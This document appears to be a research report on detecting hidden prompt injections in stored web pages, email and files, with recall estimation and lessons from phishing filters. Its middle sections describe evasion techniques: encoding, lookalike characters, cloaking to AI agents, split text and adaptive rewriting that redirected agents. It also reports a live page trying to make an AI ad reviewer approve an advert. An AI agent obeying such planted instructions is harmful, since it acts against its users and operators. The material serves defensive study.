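Planted cases can test the whole process, including text extraction and the reviewers. Grossman and Cormack stress that reviewers' mistakes also reduce recall. If reviewers of the web scan dismissed one in ten of the true cases they opened, its recall would fall from 57% to 51%. To measure such mistakes, the operator has to mix the planted pages with the others so that reviewers cannot recognise them. No agent should have access to the planted pages.

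The measured recall applies only to instructions like the planted ones. PIGuard's recall ranged from 2% to 95% across Liu's tests, so an operator could report almost any recall by choosing what to plant. Recall is especially easy to overstate for phrase searches, because the obvious source of test cases is the published attacks that also supplied the phrase list. It is better to have someone who has not seen the list write new instructions in several languages, and to plant them in different parts of a file.

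The operator should report recall separately for each kind of instruction, because overall recall depends on the mix of kinds in the stored text. Nobody knows that mix, since it includes the cases the scan missed. For example, suppose the scan catches 90% of planted instructions with explicit overrides and 20% of paraphrased ones. Overall recall is 76% if 80% of the real cases are explicit, but 41% if only 30% are.

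*Four Ledgers, Not One Score* (2026), a paper on language models as judges in biomedical research, describes a record-keeping mistake that could also spoil such a test. If the records contain reviewers' verdicts on planted errors but not the detector's own output, the "recall" calculated from them measures only how many planted errors the reviewers confirmed, so two detectors with completely different results would get the same figure. A scan's log should therefore show which stages flagged each planted page.

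### Comparing two detectors

Two detectors can provide an estimate without any reading beyond their flags. Suppose reviewers confirm 600 of the first detector's finds and 500 of the second's, and 400 pages are on both lists. The second detector found 400 of the first one's 600 cases, or two-thirds. If it also finds two-thirds of all cases, its 500 are two-thirds of the total, which must be 750:

600 × 500 / 400 = 750

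The detectors together found 700 of an estimated 750 cases, which leaves an estimated 50 that both missed. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. They mark the ones they catch and see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) traces the formula to work by Petersen in 1896 and Lincoln in 1930. Chapman's later correction for small counts also gives an estimate of 750, with a 95% interval of 731 to 769.

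The calculation assumes that the second detector is as likely to find a case the first one missed as a case the first one found. This is often false for text detectors, because they find the same easy cases. If the collection really contained 1,500 cases, and half were paraphrases that neither detector recognises, both lists and the estimate of 750 would be unchanged. The detectors would have found 47% of the cases, but the calculation would put their combined recall at 93%, and the narrow interval would not reflect the error.

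In 1998, Lawrence and Giles estimated the size of the web from the overlap between six search engines. They called the result a lower bound because the engines tended to cover the same pages. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage* reports that a later analysis, which allowed some pages to be easier to find than others, gave a figure about 2.5 times as high. In *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026), a keyword search flagged 49 of 2,000 sampled betting markets, a search by meaning flagged 56, and both flagged 30, which gives an estimated total of 91. Because the two searches probably missed some of the same markets, the study uses that number only to diagnose how the searches fail.

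Detectors that work very differently share fewer blind spots, but using them together can create the opposite error. If one looks for concealed text and the other for explicit wording, each may find cases that the other is unlikely to find. The overlap between their findings is then too small, which makes the estimate too high. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a study of Norwegian records, notes that nobody can test the independence assumption directly.

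Unchecked flags also make the estimate too high. If the second detector's list had 1,000 entries, 500 of them false, the formula would give 1,500. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) measures this effect on references within a computer-checked proof, where the estimate was too high by a factor of 1/precision. Errors from false flags and shared blind spots can cancel out and produce a plausible total by accident, so reviewers should check both lists before using the formula.

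Using more detectors improves the estimate somewhat. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources for counting cases of a disease, because with only two, the data cannot show whether the sources depend on each other. Even with three or more, the estimate depends on the statistical model. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes two models that were used to estimate how many articles a literature review had missed. Their estimates were 82 and 127 articles for one review, and 140 and 188 for another.

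Copied text can also make the estimate look far more certain than it is. If both detectors recognise a template that appears on 1,018 hosts, that one template adds more than a thousand pages to the overlap. Weaver and Collins faced this problem in *Fishing for phishes* (2007), which estimated the number of phishing sites from two published lists. They grouped similar attempts into scams and also counted blocks of network addresses. A scan could likewise count templates or hosts instead of pages.

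Nobody appears to have published an estimate of this kind for hidden instructions in stored text, or tested such a scan with weighted sampling or planted cases. Khodayari and colleagues do not describe sampling the pages that did not match their phrases. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) cites two related uses of capture–recapture. One estimated how complete a security audit of a language model was. The other estimated how many label errors a group of model judges had missed, but its intervals, though valid, were too wide to be much help.

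The résumé study by Zhang and colleagues contains enough data to try the method. After adjustment for false alarms, their cascade found about 683 résumés with concealed text, their vision detector found 558, and 517 were on both lists. The formula gives a total of about 737, which means both detectors missed about 13. The team's hand check was too small to rule out 1,800 missed résumés. Both detectors relied on GPT-5, so they probably tend to miss the same résumés, and 13 is probably too low, though the data are not enough to tell by how much.

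### What a scan report should state

An operator who can choose the test after seeing the results can make a scan look better than it is. Suppose the scan's true recall on planted cases is 75%, and the operator wants to report at least 80%. A test with 100 planted cases has about a 15% chance of giving that result, and running five such tests raises the chance of getting it at least once to more than half. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) points out a less obvious version of this problem, where reviewers bias the confidence interval by using the same sample to decide when to stop searching and to report recall. The operator should therefore fix the thresholds, sample sizes and stopping rule in advance, and draw a new sample for the final estimate.

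Disagreement between reviewers also limits the recall that anyone can measure. Grossman and Cormack estimate that a legal expert who read an entire collection would score about 65% on both recall and precision if a second expert judged the results. A written labelling rule should produce better agreement on hidden instructions, but readers can judge that only if the report states how often the reviewers disagreed. Ahmadia and colleagues suggest letting reviewers reconsider their labels after a blind first reading, as long as someone logs every change.

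| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Collection | Source, date and number of documents, and how many the software could not open or read in full |
| Unit counted | Pages, hosts or distinct wordings, preferably all three |
| Labelling rule | The written rule, the number of reviewers, and their agreement before discussion |
| Thresholds | The setting at each stage, when the operator fixed it and on what data |
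| Raw counts | Documents entering and leaving each stage, flags read and flags confirmed |
| Intervals | A 95% interval for each estimate, and the method used to calculate it |
| Recall | The method, the stages it covers and the kinds of instruction planted, or a statement that recall is unknown |

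## How authors of hidden instructions evade a scan

A scan that catches 90% of planted instructions may catch far fewer written by someone who knows how scans work. Rewording an instruction gets it past a phrase search, altered characters can confuse a classifier, and persuasion that contains no instruction falls outside the labelling rule. An author can also put the text somewhere the scan does not cover, such as an image, or show it only to AI agents, which keeps it out of the archive.

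### Rewording, other languages and altered characters

Paraphrasing or translating a hidden instruction is enough to evade a phrase search, but known authors seldom translate. In *BrowseSafe++*, which takes most of its injections from live web pages, 89% of the injections are at least partly in English, compared with 78% of the pages. In 24% of cases the injection and the page share no language, usually because someone put an English instruction on a page in another language. A scan can look for that mismatch. English may be overrepresented, however, because the tools that find injections work best in English. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) notes that developers train and test published detectors mainly on English.

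Large models detect translated attacks fairly well. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) tested six model judges on chat requests translated into Chinese, and the attacks succeeded 8% to 14% of the time.

An author can also replace letters with digits or lookalike characters, insert invisible characters, or encode the whole text. A large model can often still read the result, but a small classifier receives tokens that were rare in its training data. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) tested this with 100 harmful chat prompts encoded in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. Its classifier caught all of them when software decoded the text first, but 7% when it did not.

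A scan should decode text and convert unusual characters before searching, and repeat this until the text stops changing, because some authors encode text twice. Training the detector on disguised text also helps, as Shire and Kim's results showed for disguises their detector had already seen. Odd characters alone are weak evidence of hidden instructions, because most of the invisible ones on GitHub had innocent uses.

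### Influence without an instruction

Some text changes an agent's behaviour without telling it to do anything. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, asked two small OpenAI models to choose between pairs of tools after reading their descriptions. Adding four kinds of praise, with no checkable claims, raised a tool's share of the choices by about 43 percentage points. Praise also made one of the models, GPT-5.4-nano, more likely to pick a tool whose limit was too small for the job, from 16% of trials to 51%. It never led either model to pick a tool that covered the wrong region or language. Wang calls the results provisional, but all five models in an exploratory study favoured sales text.

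Under the functional rule, a scan should not flag these descriptions or hidden keywords in a résumé. *WAInjectBench* reports that detectors largely fail anyway on attacks with no explicit instruction, which make up 390 of its 991 malicious texts. A looser labelling rule would not help much, because it would also cover ordinary advertising.

Changing what the agent reads may work better than warning it. When Wang listed each tool's limits in separate fields and removed the sales text, GPT-5.4-nano went from choosing correctly 49% of the time to 88% in cases where a numeric limit mattered. A warning in the prompt changed the behaviour of only one of five models.

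### Images, scripts and split text

A text scan misses words inside a picture, but an agent that works from screenshots can read them. OCR recovers these words if they are legible, but it cannot help with attacks that change an image's pixels too slightly for a person to notice. *WAInjectBench* describes one such attack that makes a captioning model write the attacker's instruction into its caption, and another that makes an agent click a chosen button. The second requires access to the agent's model, so it would be hard to use against an unknown model that reads an archive later.

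Scripts can keep an instruction out of the stored page source. Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a page with a script that decodes an instruction and adds it after the page has loaded. An archive of that page holds only the encoded form. Unit 42 also describes instructions placed after the "#" in a link to a legitimate site. The destination page doesn't contain the instruction, so a scan has to search link addresses as well as page text.

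An instruction split among several elements of a page can evade a search that checks each element separately. Joining the page's text before searching it solves this problem. Splitting the instruction across documents is harder to counter. Two emails may each look harmless, but an agent that summarises the thread reads both parts of the instruction. Checking every pair in a store of two million documents would take two trillion comparisons, so the operator can realistically join only documents that an agent is likely to read together. *BrowseSafe++* includes 72 injections placed across pages but doesn't give a separate detection rate for them.

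### Pages that only agents see

Cloaking means serving different content to different visitors. *A Whole New World* (2025) describes sites that choose what to serve based on the visitor's declared name, its network address, or whether it runs scripts. A site could use any of these to send an instruction to an AI agent and a harmless page to an archive's crawler, so a later scan of the archive would not find the instruction.

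*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* measured how often popular sites served AI agents different content in October 2026. The researchers requested each page as the Chrome browser and under 15 other identities, most of them AI or search bots. They repeated the Chrome request to see how much the page changed on its own. The method found 97% of the differences planted in a test.

Across 4,705 sites, requests sent under AI names received altered content 3.2% to 4.6% of the time, but requests from an unknown bot also received it on 2.9% of sites. Only four sites addressed AI systems in text that browsers did not receive. Two served documentation for coding agents, and one served an introduction for AI readers. The fourth, a major news publisher, served a bank's sponsored copy. The researchers searched for phrases aimed at AI systems and found them on 77 sites, 76 of which showed browsers the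 same text. A scan that used a single identity would therefore have retrieved nearly all the text for AI systems that this study found.

The study provides little evidence about cloaking aimed at agents whose identity a site can verify. A site can check whether a request comes from an address that the agent's developer has published, but the researchers could test only one such agent, on 326 pages.

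Sites that refuse crawlers outright probably leave a larger gap in archives. Between 16% and 25% of sites refused requests made under the name of Common Crawl's bot, depending on the connection. The real crawler may be refused less often, since Anthropic's verified fetcher received 77% of the pages that sites had refused to an unverified request under its name. A company can avoid both problems for its own agents by saving each page as the agent received it.

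### A benchmark built from live pages

*BrowseSafe++*, by researchers at Perplexity and Purdue University, contains 38,675 pairs of web pages, each an attacked page and its clean copy. Of these pairs, 32,187 use injections that a deployed browser agent encountered between September 2025 and September 2026, and the rest come from an earlier benchmark. The researchers kept each injection's wording but had models rewrite the page around it to remove private details.

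The pages cover 12 kinds of site, including news, forums, shared documents and email. The injections use 24 types of attack in 18 kinds of location. Each page comes as HTML, Markdown, an accessibility outline and a screenshot. The table gives F1 scores for some of the detectors. BrowseSafe-Guard is the benchmark's own pair of small detectors, one for text and one for screenshots. The others are general models prompted to classify the page.

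| Detector | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility outline | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.3 | 93.3 | 93.0 | 93.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.6 | 91.3 | 91.6 | Not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 89.7 | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.9 | 90.1 | 90.7 | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.2 | 89.5 | 87.4 | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 80.0 | 79.5 | 83.2 | 78.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 79.1 | 70.4 | 76.3 | Not tested |
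| GPT-5.4 nano | 78.0 | 71.8 | 78.4 | 37.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.9 | 71.8 | 72.6 | 64.8 |

The top two keep their places in all three text formats, but the order below them changes. GPT-5.5 scores higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro on HTML but lower on the other two. Across all detectors, Kendall's tau between the HTML and Markdown rankings is 0.79. Some reversals involve less than a point and hardly matter, but other differences are large enough to affect a purchase. DeepSeek loses almost 9 points on Markdown, and GPT-5.4 nano scores half as high on screenshots as on text.

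BrowseSafe-Guard probably leads partly because it was trained on 29,500 pairs from the same collection. Its training also rewarded it for scoring each attacked page above its clean copy, which discourages it from relying on the page's topic or style. At a stricter threshold, the text detector's F1 stayed above 90 and it flagged 0.8% to 1.2% of clean pages, which is still at least 8,000 false flags per million.

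### Attackers who revise after failure

The researchers then tested an attacker that revised failed injections. For each of 1,024 tasks, they placed the original injection on a page and ran an agent. If the attack failed, one model analyzed what the agent had done and another rewrote the injection, for up to 64 attempts. The attacker could change the wording, format and position of the injection, but not the user's task or the rest of the page. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

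| Agent | Original injection | After revision | Revised, to change the answer | Revised, to change files, messages or other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93.6% | 98.0% | 82.1% |
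| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95.0% | 96.9% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

To test whether text that evades a detector loses some of its effect on the agent, the researchers put BrowseSafe-Guard in front of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and repeated the experiment. The detector blocked 94.5% of the pages with original injections. But after eight attempts, the attacker had succeeded on 60% of tasks, compared with 79% without the detector. After 64 attempts, the attacker had succeeded on 84%, compared with 94% without it. In nearly all of these successes, the revised text had passed the detector and still redirected the agent. The detector made attacks slower to develop, but it also blocked 6.9% of clean pages.

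In 182 of the 194 successful attacks that changed data, the guarded agent also completed the user's task, so users would often have had no reason to suspect anything.

Other studies agree that fixed tests overstate how well defences work. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 published defences against jailbreaks and injections, most of them more than 90% of the time. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a study that bypassed all eight indirect-injection defences it tried. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that no current model was fully robust.

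These attackers could see how the target responded, an advantage that a stored document's author usually lacks because a private scan sends back no response. The author can still practise on detectors that anyone can download, which is a reason to include at least one that outsiders cannot obtain, such as a classifier trained on the organisation's own documents.

### What has appeared on live sites

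In March 2026, Unit 42 described 22 techniques that it had seen on live websites, including most of those above. The most elaborate page advertised military glasses with a fake discount and invented customer comments. It contained 24 attempts to make an AI ad reviewer approve the advertisement. The attempts used invisible text, lookalike characters, several languages, nested encodings and a script, and the page's author had labelled the layers in the code. If a security tool caught 23 of the attempts, the last might still reach the reviewer. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which this worked on a real ad-checking system.

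Most of the injections Unit 42 found were much simpler. In 85% of cases the author relied on social engineering, such as a claim of authority or a supposed security update. Multiple languages, split text and garbled text each accounted for about 2%. Three-quarters of the pages contained only one injection. The most common aim, at 29%, was to produce irrelevant output. Unit 42 does not say how many pages these percentages are based on.

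That fits the earlier evidence that most known cases are crude, but the two collections differ in how often the instructions are visible. Of the injections Unit 42 collected, 38% were in plain view. Among the instructions whose visibility Khodayari and colleagues could determine, fewer than 2% were visible, or 8% of those in ordinary page elements. A scan that looks only for concealed text could therefore miss a large share of the attacks that Unit 42 sees.

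### Whether time favours the defender

Stored text can be rescanned as detectors improve, and its author could not have tested it against a detector that did not yet exist. New attacks are another reason to rescan. *BrowseSafe++* had recorded 481 combinations of attack type, location and goal by the end of 2025, and another 133 appeared by September 2026. A detector trained in 2025 had seen no examples of those 133, although some may have been easy to catch anyway.

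The advantage is smaller on the open web, where a page can change after the crawler leaves. Khodayari and colleagues found that a third of the instructions in page elements were gone three months later, and an author could also remove one deliberately. If an archive visits a page once a month and an instruction is displayed for two days, the archive would capture it about one time in 15, and even a better detector couldn't later find an instruction the archive had missed. Emails and uploaded files are safer because the organisation keeps the same copy that its agents read, except for any images or linked content that loads from elsewhere.

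A later detector also cannot undo harm. An assistant may read an email seconds after it arrives, and a scan six months later can only help investigators find out what happened. Having more time clearly helps the defender when no agent has read the collection yet, because the organisation can finish the scan before giving agents access.

### Why known cases look crude

Searchers mostly find crude hidden instructions partly because those are what they search for. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 crude instructions and 1,000 subtle ones, and a phrase search finds 80% of the crude ones and 2% of the subtle ones. It returns 800 crude instructions and 20 subtle ones. Judging from those results, about 98% of the hidden instructions would seem to be crude, when only half are.

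The same effect helps explain why overrides made up 99% of what Khodayari and colleagues found in their phrase search. They warn that their results do not rule out subtler methods. *BrowseSafe++* instead used a classifier to find many of its pages, and only 11% of its injections are of the "ignore previous instructions" type. The two figures are not directly comparable because *BrowseSafe++* uses narrower categories, but the search method clearly affects which injections are found.

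*BrowseSafe++* used flagging and voting steps that favoured recognisable instructions, so it cannot be used to estimate how common persuasion without instructions is. It also cannot be used to estimate how often authors hide text from view, because the injection had to appear in all four page formats, including the screenshot. This check removed 30% of the remaining live-site pages.

Searches that do not depend on wording give a better idea of what phrase lists miss. In the cloaking study, the researchers found three of the four sites with special text for AI systems only by reading the differences themselves. The résumé study searched for concealed text, and most of what it found contained no instructions. But the GitHub census also searched for concealed text and found only 43 attacks on other people's agents among 142.7 million items. GitHub, at least, does not seem to contain many well-worded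 attacks in hidden text, though the census could not count attacks in plain view.

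## What spam and phishing filters have shown

Phishing detectors have reached far lower false-positive rates on real mail than anyone has shown for trained detectors of hidden instructions, even with senders trying to evade them. But phishing detectors could use information that a scan of stored text often lacks, such as who sent a message and whether anyone clicked its link.

### Spam and targeted phishing

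Spam is a poor comparison for hidden instructions because it is much more common. In Ling-Spam, a test collection from a linguistics mailing list, 481 of 2,893 messages are spam, or one in six. At that base rate, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate has a precision of 95%. The same detector would have a precision of 0.07% when looking for hidden instructions on the web. Spammers also have to reach many people, so a filter can often recognise spam by its volume.

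Targeted phishing is a closer match to hidden instructions. The attacker writes to one person or a few, often in a colleague's name, to get money or a password. Wassermann, Meyer and colleagues (*Targeted Attacks*, 2023) describe such emails as rare and severely damaging. They also note that researchers define them differently, so published rates are hard to compare, as they are for hidden instructions.

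Ordinary filters miss emails that impersonate an employee because they look for malicious content, such as malware or a link to a known bad site, or for one message sent to hundreds of people. Cidon, Gavish and colleagues examined 3,000 such attacks in *High Precision Detection of Business Email Compromise* (2019). About 60% had no link and consisted only of plain text, such as a request for an urgent bank transfer. Most hidden instructions are also a few sentences of plain text with nothing technically wrong with them.

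### Results from four detectors

Ho, Sharma and colleagues searched nearly four years of mail at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory for emails that led employees to fake login pages (*Detecting Credential Spearphishing Attacks in Enterprise Settings*, 2017). Cidon and colleagues describe a product that the security company Barracuda sells to catch impersonation of employees. Ho, Cidon and colleagues looked for phishing sent from hijacked employee accounts at 92 organisations (*Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale*, 2019). Whittaker, Ryner and Nazif describe the classifier behind Google's list of phishing websites (*Large-Scale Automatic Classification of Phishing Pages*, 2010).

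The second and fourth sets of results are companies' figures for their own systems, and Barracuda staff also helped write the third study. In the table, a true case is a campaign in the first row, an email in the second, a combination of sender and subject in the third, and a web page in the fourth.

| Target | Collection | True cases per million | False flags per million | Precision | Reported recall |
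|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake login pages, one laboratory | 373 million emails | 0.05 | 40 | 0.2% | 89% |
| Impersonated employees | 200 million emails, half for testing | 21 | 0.2 | 98.2% | 96.9% |
| Hijacked accounts | 87 million emails | 1.3 | 3.6 | 23.3% | 87.3% |
| Phishing pages, August 2009 | 1.5 million pages | 11,200 | 110 | 98.9% | 91.9% |

Each of the three email detectors faced a base rate that was either lower than the web's 8 hidden instructions per million or less than three times as high. Two of them also raised fewer than 7 false flags per million, the limit for a web scan if half its flags are to be true. Cidon and colleagues estimated the 0.2% precision in the first row because the original study doesn't report precision.

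The figures for Barracuda's product are not quite consistent. With 21 attacks per million emails and 96.9% recall, a precision of 98.2% implies one false flag in 2.7 million emails, but the reported rate is one in 5.3 million. Even the higher rate is only about a twentieth of what would be acceptable for a web scan.

The precision of Google's phishing filter depended heavily on which pages it checked. Those pages came from users' reports and from links in spam, so a relatively large share of them, 1.1%, were phishing. If only 8 pages per million had been phishing, the same recall and false-positive rate would have given a precision of about 6%.

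### What kept false alarms low

Ho and colleagues (2017) considered only emails with a link that someone had clicked, because a fake login page can steal a password only if somebody opens it. That left 2 million of the 373 million emails. They assessed the link and the sender separately. For the link, they counted employees' earlier visits to the same host and the days since the first visit. For a sender who might be using a trusted person's name, they counted the days on which that name and address had appeared together. The detector did not use the text of the messages, which the laboratory withheld for privacy reasons.

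One phishing detector ranked emails because there were too few known attacks to train a classifier. Each email's score was the number of other emails that it equalled or exceeded in suspiciousness on every feature, so an email from an unknown sender scored low if its link led to a site that employees often visited. The detector raised alerts for the highest-ranked emails, with a budget of ten a day. It caught 17 of 19 attack campaigns, while three standard methods for finding unusual data caught at most 4 on the same budget. The best of those methods needed 91 alerts a day to catch 17.

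The budget made even a precision of 0.2% tolerable. Analysts dismissed 98% of alerts in about two seconds each after looking at the subject, sender and link, and spent about 30 seconds on each of the others. A month of alerts took one analyst less than 15 minutes, or about ten hours over the whole test. A reviewer of stored text will often need more than two seconds to decide whether a sentence is a quotation, but some false matches will be obvious enough to dismiss just as quickly.

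Barracuda's product works in two stages. The first checks only the header, looking for an employee's name paired with an address that the employee does not normally use. Alone, it caught every attack in the test set and wrongly flagged one in 6,300 emails, but only 11.7% of the emails it flagged were attacks. The second stage examines the text and any links. It raised that share to 98.2% but missed about 3% of the attacks. The phrases most typical of the attacks included "urgent", "response" and "need complete", which are too common in ordinary mail to be useful as a first test.

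Words mattered even less in detecting phishing from hijacked accounts. Ho and colleagues (2019) trained a random forest classifier, which combines the votes of many decision trees. By the software's own measure of importance, the popularity of the linked site accounted for 42% of the classifier's decisions, the number of recipients for 34%, and the similarity of the recipient list to earlier ones for 17%. A check for about 150 phrases common in phishing accounted for only 6%. An earlier system, which modelled each employee's writing style and habits, had a false-positive rate of 1% to 10%.

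False alarms were spread unevenly across organisations. Over four months, 44 of the 92 had none, while three had 193 between them, about three-fifths of the total. A company that buys a detector because of its low average false-positive rate may therefore still get many false alarms.

Whittaker and colleagues used the reputation of a page as well as its contents. No phishing page in their data had a high PageRank, Google's measure of a page's importance based on the links to it. Google also reported that almost all phishing pages were on domains that sent almost nothing but spam. If the classifier flagged a popular page, a person had to check it before Google blocked it, because wrongly blocking it would affect many users.

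### How the studies judged recall

The reported recall figures are less reliable than the false-positive rates, because each study measured recall against a list of attacks that the detector or its authors had helped to compile.

At the Berkeley laboratory, only 7 of the 19 campaigns came from an independent record of incidents. Staff found the other 12 by checking alerts from earlier and alternative versions of the same detector. The detector caught 6 of the 7 independent cases, which is compatible with a true recall from 42% to nearly 100%.

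The study of hijacked accounts allows a better estimate. Users reported 61 incidents in the test period, and the detector found 47 of them, or 77%. The published figure of 87.3% is higher because it also counts 49 incidents that only the detector found, which bring its total to 96. The capture–recapture formula gives an estimated total of 61 × 96 / 47, or about 125 incidents, 15 more than users and the detector found together. The real total is probably higher, because both users and the detector were more likely to notice phishing that went to many people. Some of the misses were attacks with attachments, which the detector did not try to catch.

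In the same counts, users had reported only 47 of the 96 incidents the detector caught. Recipients could see these emails, yet some that reached dozens of people went unreported. People would presumably report hidden instructions much less often.

Cidon and colleagues defined an attack as an email that uses an employee's name with an outside address, and they found attacks for their test by running searches that matched this definition. They assumed that everything else was clean, so an email from "HR team" or a hijacked account did not count as a miss. As a partial check, they looked at five customers that had reported missed attacks. In the month of those reports, the product caught 60 attacks and the customers reported 5 misses. Two of the missed attacks impersonated someone outside the company, and one used a generic name.

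Google evaluated its phishing classifier against its own published list, most of which the classifier had produced. Whittaker and colleagues do cite an outside study in which the list contained 97% of the phishing pages examined within two hours of an attack. That study used its own selection of phishing pages, so it provides little evidence about pages that nobody had noticed.

### How senders adapted

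Early spam filters commonly used naive Bayes, which gives each word a weight:

weight = log (share of spam containing the word / share of legitimate mail containing it)

The filter adds up the weights, adjusts for how common spam is, and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose a message is 10 points above the threshold and the spammer knows several innocent words, each with a weight of −1.5. Adding seven of them lowers the total by 10.5, so the message passes even though its sales pitch has not changed.

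In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues tested an ordinary naive Bayes filter on the Ling-Spam dataset. The filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages. When a simulated spammer who knew the filter's weights could add up to 20 words to each message, the filter missed all 481. When the spammer could instead replace up to 20 words with synonyms, the filter missed 408.

They then built a filter that accounted for this behaviour. For each message, it estimated the probability that a spammer had started with a more obvious spam message and changed it just enough to get through. The filter missed 93 messages with added words and 164 with synonyms, and raised at most one false alarm in either test. The result depends on the strong assumption that the filter's designer knows which changes the spammer can make and how much of a drawback each one is to the spammer.

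When spammers and the filter both kept adapting, the filter's performance alternated between two levels. Spammers added the most innocent-looking words, and the retrained filter learned to associate those words with spam. The spammers then switched to other words. Once the first group disappeared from spam, it began to look innocent again, so the spammers went back to it.

Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* distinguishes active attacks from passive ones. An active attacker can send test messages and see which get through, while a passive attacker has to guess. According to Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), Lowd and Meek found passive attacks with random or common words ineffective against naive Bayes filters.

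Someone who hides an instruction in an archive is usually a passive attacker, unable to test wording against the detector, but may not need to guess which words look innocent. A sentence planted in a 30-page report is already surrounded by thousands of legitimate words, which count in its favour when a detector adds up word weights.

Filter operators responded to new attacks mainly by retraining their classifiers. Barracuda's first text classifier used a fixed list of suspicious phrases, which attackers could evade by changing a word. The developers had to update the list daily, so they switched to a classifier that learned phrases from labelled examples. This classifier could still miss unfamiliar requests. It missed one attack that asked for gift card details, which no attack in the training data had done. When customers report a miss or a false alarm, the developers add it to the next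 training set. Google retrained its classifier every day on about ten million URLs from the previous three months.

Attackers can also corrupt a filter by supplying misleading examples for its retraining. Virus Bulletin describes an experiment in which poisoned training data made a filter more likely to treat legitimate mail as spam. Barracuda's staff therefore check users' reports before training on them. Google limited each domain to 150 URLs a week in its training data. A detector retrained on confirmed finds from its own scans needs a similar limit, or one template copied to a thousand pages could dominate what it learns.

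The four studies use data from 2009 to 2018, before criminals could use language models to write their emails. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) points out that these models can remove the typos and poor language that once marked many phishing emails. This probably has little effect on detectors that rely on senders and links, but those that rely on wording could do worse now than their published results suggest.

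### Looking back at delivered mail

Mail services can remove a message after delivery. When a new email arrives in a customer's mailbox, the mail provider notifies Barracuda's product, which classifies the email and moves any attack to a quarantine folder. In most cases this happens before the message reaches the user's phone or computer. The product can also read older mail, so if the developers discover that a new trick has been getting through, they can search past messages for other examples and update the classifiers. Cidon and colleagues do not report how many attacks they have found this way.

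The two studies by Ho and colleagues provide better evidence because both searched stored mail, and both found real attacks that had escaped every check at the time of delivery. The search at the Berkeley laboratory uncovered two attacks that had stolen employees' passwords without the security team noticing. The search for hijacked accounts found 77 incidents that nobody had reported.

Later information also improves the labels. Google tested its classifier on pages from the first half of August 2009, using a list of phishing pages from ten days after the collection ended. Precision was 98.9% and recall was 91.9%, compared with 97.5% and 95.0% in an earlier test that used labels made sooner after collection. Whittaker and colleagues attribute the change to the better labels. Some apparent false alarms had turned out to be phishing, as had some pages the classifier had passed as clean. A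 team that measures recall on the day it scans stored text may overestimate it for the same reason.

Antivirus software is another precedent. A malware signature is a pattern that identifies a known malicious file, and after an update the software can check files already on the disk. An operator can likewise search stored text for the wording of each newly reported hidden instruction. This takes little computation but finds only known wordings. An operator who keeps a searchable index can run each new search without extracting the text again.

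### What carries over to stored text

A company's mailboxes provide most of the information that made phishing detectors work. A web archive provides much less.

| Useful to phishing detectors | Company mailboxes | Web archive |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's history | Yes, if the company keeps a few months of mail | No sender, though some pages name an author |
| Reputation of the source | Yes | For domains, but seldom for individual contributors |
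| A suspicious link | In some attacks | Seldom, since most known instructions ask for junk output |
| Record of who opened it | Often, including agents if the company logs them | No |
| Reports from users | Some | Almost none |
| A narrow target | Possible, such as requests to send data outside | Possible, but it excludes most known cases |

Sender history should help most with hidden instructions inside phishing emails, such as those Barracuda found in 2026. Those emails also contain a message for the human recipient, so an existing phishing detector may catch them without examining the hidden part. Hidden instructions would be harder to catch in an email from a genuine supplier whose account or document template an attacker has altered, because the sender has a good history.

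An unfamiliar sender is weak evidence on its own. At the Berkeley laboratory, about 40% of sender names appeared in only one email. Ho and colleagues calculated that flagging new names would have produced more than 1.1 million alerts, even after excluding names that later became regular correspondents. It would be more useful to flag an email only if the sender is new and the message contains text a person cannot see. A detector also needs time to build up history. With one month of history instead of six, the laboratory's detector missed one more attack and raised a median of 18 alerts a day instead of 7.

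A website's reputation is a poor guide to whether it contains a hidden instruction, because most known instructions come from site operators, many of whom run ordinary sites. Reputation should work better for comments, job postings and shared documents, where a searcher can check how old an account is and what else it has posted. Edit history can partly replace sender history. If an outside account added one sentence to a three-year-old document last week, that sentence deserves a closer look than the rest. An archive with several copies of a page can show roughly when a sentence appeared, though not who wrote it. None of the four studies tested these substitutes.

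The ranking method from the Berkeley laboratory would suit stored text because it needs no labelled attacks. An operator could score each passage on how well it is concealed, how recently it was added and how much it differs from the surrounding text, then give reviewers the passages that rank highest on all three. However, the method missed two campaigns, one of them because it used a page hosted on Dropbox, which had a good reputation. A ranking that requires concealment would similarly miss an instruction in plain view.

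A record of which documents an agent has opened could serve the same purpose as clicks did at the laboratory. An investigator checking whether an attack has already happened can start with those documents, which may be a small part of the collection. The record does not help an organisation that wants to screen a collection before any agent reads it.

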